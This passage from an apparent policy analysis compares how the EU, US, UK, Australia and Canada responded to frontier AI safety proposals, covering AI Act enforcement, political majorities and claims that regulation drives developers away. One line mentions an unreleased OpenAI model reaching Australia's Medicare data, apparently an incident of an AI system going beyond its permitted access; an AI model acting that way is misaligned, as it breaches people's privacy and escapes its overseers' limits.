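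These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use these powers.

The law may also fail to cover some unreleased models. It applies to models that developers place on the EU market, and its definition excludes models still in research and development. The OpenAI model that reached Australia's Medicare data was unreleased. Regulators can argue that the duties cover the whole life of a model that a company intends to sell in the EU, but a developer could dispute how far they apply during training.

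#### Why this case produced a law

When ChatGPT made general-purpose models a public issue, the Parliament already had a draft bill, committees responsible for it and a timetable, so its members did not have to persuade anyone to start one. They could add a few articles to a law that most governments wanted for other reasons. Member governments that disliked those articles would have had to risk losing the whole law to remove them.

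The request was also moderate, since developers could keep building and selling models and the largest developers already tested theirs. A pause or ban would probably have failed, given how hard France, Germany and Italy resisted the duties that passed.

### What best accounts for the differences

| Case | AI incident beforehand | Majority ready to pass a law | Bill already under way | Expert or industry testimony | Binding duty |
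|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, licensing | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| United States, ban | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes, from July 2026 | No: a majority, but no government bill | No | Yes | No |
| Australia | Yes | Undecided | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Canada | No | No: a minority government | Yes | Yes | No |
| European Union | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every legislature heard expert testimony, so it cannot explain why they responded differently. It may still be necessary, since members need someone to tell them what to require. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's letter seems to have mattered more to Burnham than similar warnings from campaigners, perhaps because it came from the government's own experts.

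Incidents prompted the fastest reactions, including the Australian hearing and the American probe. These countries have not yet passed a frontier AI law in response, while the EU passed one without a comparable incident. But the attacks of 2026 happened only months ago, and the EU took more than three years to get from first draft to final text. Australia could still pass a reporting law in less time than that.

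The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments will accept more economic cost once they see AI safety as a security matter. Burnham's reaction to the cyberattack fits this argument, but Trump's policy does not, because he also treats AI as a security matter yet concludes that the United States must stay ahead of China.

The best explanation of the record is that parliaments acted on AI safety proposals when they had both a willing majority and an existing bill. Only the EU had both. Canada lacked a secure majority for its bill, and Britain had a majority but no bill. Britain's treatment of chatbots also supports this explanation. According to a minister's answer published by Westminster Brief, the government took powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which is mostly about other things.

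Six cases cannot prove this, because with four possible causes and one success, several explanations fit equally well. A bill may itself result from political will, in which case its existence explains little. The EU also has fewer leading developers than the United States, so its rules fall mostly on foreign companies. France and Germany's resistance suggests this mattered, although California passed a law despite being home to several of the largest developers. The requests also differed, and a testing duty is easier to pass anywhere than a ban.

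### Whether national rules drive developers away

Governments often reply that strict national rules would send AI companies elsewhere. In February 2026 a British minister told the Lords that any legislation must avoid stifling innovation and keep the country globally competitive, according to Hansard. The worry has some basis, since Meta withheld an advanced model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. European users can therefore lose access even if a company keeps its offices there.

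Threats to leave are less reliable. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In a similar argument over copyright in Australia, the chair of the country's technology industry council said Australian law deterred investment, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in October 2025 that the company would be in Australia either way (Večernji list's *OpenAI odbio popustiti Australiji u sporu o autorskim pravima*). Both examples concern access to customers, and a company cannot take its customers with it when it moves.

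Supporters of regulation add that clear rules can attract business. Lord Holmes, who has proposed an AI bill of his own, pointed out that telecoms regulation had helped that industry grow, according to Westminster Brief. Hunt cited the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on research using human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. He argued that settling the ethical question early gave British embryo research an advantage. The example is encouraging, but a pause would restrict a frontier developer's work immediately, whereas the 14-day limit did not restrict researchers at first.

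The argument is therefore weak against a testing or reporting duty that applies to every company selling in a country, but much stronger against a national ban on development, because a company can train a model abroad. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could move some of its research abroad if Parliament passed Sobel's bill. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, accepts part of this point in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He wants any American ban to come with agreements that stop other countries from building superintelligence too.
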